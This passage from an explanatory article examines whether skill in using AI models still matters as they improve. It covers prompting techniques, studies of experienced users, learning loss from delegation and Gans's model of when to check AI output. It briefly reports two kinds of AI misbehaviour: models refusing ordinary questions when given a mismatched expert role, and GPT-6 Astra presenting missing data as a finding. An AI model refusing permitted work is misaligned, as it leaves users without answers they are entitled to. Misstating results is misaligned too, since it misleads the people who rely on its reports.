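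Participants also had little practice. Support agents got one three-hour training session, and only 44% of the programmers in METR's first trial had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor, so a little more practice might not have changed the result. But learning where a model fails could take months of regular use, and a new model may be released before then.

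METR's second trial suggests that such comparisons will get harder to run. A trial needs people who are willing to work without AI, and the people who gain most from it are the least willing to give it up. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, as well as trials in which everyone does the same fixed task. Fixed tasks would stop participants from holding back the work where AI helps them most, but they would be less like the participants' real work.

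## How the skill needed changes as models improve

A trial with one model can't show whether the next will take more or less skill to use. One prediction is that users will need less skill, because more general models understand plain requests and check their own work. Another is that users will need more judgment, because people give better models longer and harder tasks, and a rare mistake in a long piece of good work is hard to notice. Both could be true, since writing a good request could become easier while recognizing a wrong answer becomes harder.

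### The user's share of an upgrade

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the gain from a better model depends on its users. In the experiment, 1,893 people had ten tries to reproduce a picture as closely as possible with an image generator. Each person was randomly assigned one of three versions: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts without their knowledge.

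People using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a similarity score, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, the score rose by 0.0084, about half of the total gain. The other half came from the users, who wrote 24% longer prompts with the better model. The longer prompts brought no clear benefit when the researchers ran them through DALL-E 2.

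Automatic prompt rewriting by GPT-4 canceled 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3, because the rewrites often added unwanted details or changed the meaning. But GPT-4 had only the prompt. A current model that could look at the target picture would probably do better.

The upgrade helped weaker users more. The regression by Jahani and colleagues implies that the weakest users gained about twice as much as the strongest, if its skill scale runs to 100, as the average gain suggests. They explain the narrowing with a formula. If a model has capacity θ and a user with skill s puts effort x into a prompt, the quality of the result is

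Q = 1 − e^(−θsx).

A user who maximizes quality minus k for each unit of effort will put in ln(θs/k) / (θs) units of effort and reach a quality of 1 − k/(θs). The table uses k = 0.1 and compares a user with a skill of 1 to one with a skill of 0.5.

| Model capacity θ | Skilled user: quality (effort) | Less skilled user: quality (effort) | Gap in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% (3.7) | 20% (1.8) | 40 points |
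| 0.5 | 80% (3.2) | 60% (3.7) | 20 points |
| 1 | 90% (2.3) | 80% (3.2) | 10 points |

Each doubling of capacity halves the gap between the users. Jahani and colleagues also write that a better model leads people to put in more effort, but in their formula this is true only until quality reaches about 63%, after which a better model needs less effort. The long prompts for DALL-E 3 may therefore belong to an early stage of the technology.

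The experiment tested only how well people ask for what they want. The target picture was on the screen beside the result, so users could compare the two to see what was wrong.

### Prompting techniques

Tests with text models also suggest that some prompting techniques lose their value. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models from three families on 218 Python programming tasks, using plain requests and four techniques, such as adding worked examples or telling the model to reason step by step. The techniques helped GPT-4o less than they had helped GPT-3.5, and some made its results worse. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still benefited substantially from examples, but this may be because it was far smaller than the leading models of its time. Results for Mistral's models were mixed. All six models date from 2023 or 2024.

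Another popular technique is to tell the model to act as an expert. Knowledge at Wharton reports that researchers tested this with six models on about 500 graduate-level questions and found no consistent improvement. Models told to act as an expert in the wrong field sometimes refused to answer, in some cases on more than 10 of 25 attempts. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, said that such roles matter less now than when language models first came out, though they still affect tone and presentation.

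The wording of prompts still matters. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt can produce very different results from the same model (*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, 2025). *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, concludes that later ones may not need carefully written examples but can still be sensitive to phrasing, output format and the available tools. But if nobody can predict which wording will work, an expert has no advantage over a beginner.

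Users still have to state what they want. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) tested how well models predict what users expect of an answer. Users expressed 2.91 expectations on average. The best model predicted only about 40% of them, even with far more guesses than there were expectations, so a user with three requirements would typically have to spell out about two. Models were better at predicting preferences about organization and presentation than practical constraints or rules the work had to follow. Someone who knows the job can state those constraints and rules without any special prompting technique.

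### Do experienced users get better results?

Usage data give some support to the idea that skill still matters. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a recurring analysis of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users attempt higher-value tasks and get a successful response more often. According to PPC Land, the analysis drew on a million conversations from one week in February and compared people who had used Claude for at least six months with newer users. The raw difference in success was about 5 percentage points, according to The Decoder. It was 3 points after adjusting for the type of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for the model, the purpose and the user's country.

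The difference may not come from learning. Suppose half of all new users succeed 69% of the time and the other half 61%, for an average of 65%. If everyone in the weaker half gives up within six months, the remaining users average 69%, although nobody has improved. Early users may also have been more technically skilled before they started. Following the same users over time would show how much they learn, and repeating this with each new model would show whether experience is becoming more or less valuable. In conversation records, an error that the user discovers a week later may also look like a success.

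The January edition of the index contains evidence for the rival prediction. Anthropic found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer, as in METR's tests. If people give a better model longer tasks, it may fail about as often as the old one did. Anthropic also found that the education level of Claude's answers tends to match that of the user's input. A beginner who doesn't know the technical terms may therefore get a less advanced answer than a specialist with the same problem, though specialists also ask harder questions, which may explain part of the match.

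### Learning less by delegating

Checking AI's work takes knowledge of the subject, and relying on AI can prevent people from acquiring it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant understood the library less well afterward and were worse at reading and debugging code. They were not significantly faster on average.

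InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that the trial had 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, and that the AI group scored 17% lower on the comprehension test. In that group, participants who asked the assistant about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose their own approach, and the stronger engineers may have preferred to ask about concepts, so the trial doesn't prove that people who delegate would learn more by changing approach.

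Anthropic, which published the trial, had earlier estimated that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%, so the lack of a time saving in the trial may be specific to learning something new. The trial measured people's failure to acquire new skills, and it can't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. The customer support agents' performance during outages suggests that AI doesn't always prevent learning. Those agents had to decide whether to send each suggested reply, whereas an engineer who delegates a whole program may never study the result.

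### What people infer from one answer

Nobody can test a model on everything, so users infer its other abilities from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collecting 18,972 judgments on 79 kinds of task. For each judgment, a participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

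People saw most random pairs of questions as unrelated and left their estimates unchanged. Errors had more influence than correct answers, with a statistical model trained on the judgments predicting a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

A better model can be less useful when users make reasonable but wrong inferences about what it can do. Suppose one model can do arithmetic but no calculus, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. After a few questions, a user gives the first model only arithmetic, but gives the second all three subjects, because a model that can do multivariable calculus can presumably do the simpler kind. With 100 questions in each subject, the first model gets 100% of its questions right and the second gets only 67%.

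Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted expectations of eight models with the models' actual answers. When mistakes did little harm, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When users would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% sure it would be correct, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379. In that setting, the score is almost entirely the average chance of error people would expect on questions the model gets wrong, so people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly.

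The ranking is uncertain because the best score in the high-stakes setting was only 0.392 and the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions. But people would have overestimated all eight models in this way. The models date from 2023, and people's expectations may have changed since.

Other research suggests that users don't easily correct their expectations. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) notes that users tend to decide flatly that a model can or can't do something. In *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025), participants often assumed that wrong answers were right, and sometimes doubted their own judgment when they disagreed with the AI. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that people's ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance, which would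 make user satisfaction weak evidence that a model works.

Morris and colleagues distinguish a model's measured jaggedness from the jaggedness its users perceive. The two can differ because users struggle to get the performance a benchmark records, or because the benchmark omits their tasks. A model's test scores could therefore become more even without the model seeming more even to users. They propose measuring the difference but report no measurements. They also suggest that a model could warn users about its weak areas and recommend a better model for the task, which would work only if it could identify those areas reliably.

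### The value of knowing where a model fails

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) works out when it is useful to know a model's weak areas. He compares a model to a bridge. The pylons are things the model knows, and the spans between them are questions it has to answer by extrapolation. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 meters and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but a person crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long, dangerous spans. Weighted by distance, the average span is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters, so the bridge is riskier to cross than the 5-meter average suggests. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but 80% of the distance is still on the long ones.

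In the full model, the value of using AI for a task is 1 minus (expected error / q), where q is the error the user can tolerate. A high q means that mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. The density of pylons, λ, represents the extent of the AI's knowledge. With randomly placed pylons, the average error is 1/(3λ), so the results depend only on R = 3λq, the tolerable error divided by the average error.

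The table compares two users. One knows only the model's average error and must use AI for everything or not at all. The other can tell how reliable the model is on each task and doesn't use it where it would do harm.

| R | Value to the user who knows only the average | Value to the user who knows where AI is reliable | Gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (doesn't use AI) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
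| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Less than 0.01 |

As R rises from 1 to 4, knowing a model's weak areas loses nearly all its value, as people who expect users to need less skill would predict. But R also depends on the task. If a model's knowledge doubles and people respond by giving it tasks that tolerate half as much error, R stays the same, and they need to know its weak areas as much as before. Which prediction comes true therefore depends on whether models improve faster than their tasks become less tolerant of error.

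Gans applies the same argument to the slower and more expensive reasoning modes that many AI systems offer. A well-informed user would choose the fast mode for easy tasks and pay for reasoning on hard ones, but would work without AI if even the reasoning mode was too unreliable. Learning to tell these tasks apart can be quick in a narrow, repetitive job, but it is slow when tasks vary widely, because experience with one is little help in judging the next.

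In the model, tasks are points on a line and the gaps follow a particular assumed pattern, so its numbers are not estimates for any real system.

### When to audit and when to check

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a revised version of the paper, Gans (2026) applies the argument to companies that choose AI by its benchmark scores. Each company's mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's, so a company will get worse results than the benchmark suggests if it mostly uses the model for tasks that the model does badly.

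Suppose a model makes a serious error in 2% of the letters it writes and misreads 30% of charts. A correct result saves $10 of working time, and an uncaught error costs $40. Checking a result costs $2 and catches 90% of errors. When a check catches an error, staff have to do the task themselves, so using the model saves nothing on that task. The table gives the average gain per task.

| | Benchmark with half letters, half charts | Company with 90% letters | Company with 80% charts |
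|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $2.00 | $7.60 | −$2.20 |
| Check everything | $5.76 | $7.33 | $4.58 |
| Check only charts | $6.40 | $8.48 | $4.84 |

When companies can't check the model's results, the benchmark average makes it look worth buying, but the company with many charts would lose money on it. Suppose a company that can't check results thinks it is equally likely to have either mix of work. It can expect to gain $2.70 per task if it adopts the model without an audit, and $3.80 if it first audits its work and adopts the model only when most of the work is letters. Over 10,000 tasks, the audit is worth up to $11,000.

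A company gains with either mix if it checks only charts, so it doesn't need the audit before adopting the model. But it needs to know that charts are the problem, and a single benchmark score would hide that. Gans therefore recommends that AI providers report performance for each category of task.

Checking pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of checking.

In the example, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 5.6%. If a new model misread only 4% of charts, the company could stop checking them. But if an uncaught error cost $400, checking would be worthwhile down to an error rate of 0.56%. If an uncaught error still cost $40 but the remaining errors were so subtle that a checker caught only 30% of them, checking would be worthwhile only above an error rate of 16.7%. When errors are rare and subtle, ordinary checking can therefore cost more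 than it saves, even though the errors still do harm. The company would then need a better checker, such as a specialist or a program that tests the result.

### Expert tasks with less expertise

Better models also reduce the skill people need to produce expert work, as Mollick's game console illustrated. This can make harmful projects easier too. Morris and colleagues argue that complex harmful projects rarely rely on a single narrow skill. A model that excels in one area but is weak in others still needs a capable user to supply the missing skills. As its weakest areas improve, the user has to supply fewer of them.

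Morris and colleagues therefore recommend tracking a model's capability floor as well as its most dangerous strengths. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how much the skill barrier has fallen. An unskilled person with harmful aims may also fail to notice when the model is wrong, but this obstacle shrinks as models become more reliable.

### What users still need to know

Prompting tricks will probably become outdated first. Assigning the model an expert role already does little for accuracy, and step-by-step instructions help less with some newer models. Explaining the purpose of the work and the rules it must follow should remain useful for longer, because the best model in the test of user expectations missed most of them. These explanations may also become less necessary if models gain lasting memory and can learn a user's requirements from earlier corrections.

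Knowledge of a model's weak areas also goes out of date quickly, but users may not notice. Gans describes a trap in which people avoid a task because the model once failed at it, and so never discover that a newer version can do it. His argument assumes that upgrades never make a model worse at anything, but prompts that work with one version can fail with the next, as Jahani and colleagues point out. A user can guard against both problems by keeping a small set of real tasks with known answers and rerunning them after each upgrade.

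The ability to recognize a wrong answer will probably remain necessary for longer, at least in work that no program can check. Models can't yet fully take over this job. Even GPT-6 Astra presented missing data as a finding when Epoch tested it. The trial by Shen and Tamkin suggests that people who want to keep this ability should do some of the work themselves, particularly while learning a subject.

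Judging how much an error would matter is the skill least likely to become outdated, because it depends more on the user's situation than on the model. A misread chart may be harmless in a private note but very expensive in a contract. A model can't take that difference into account without information about how the user will use the answer.
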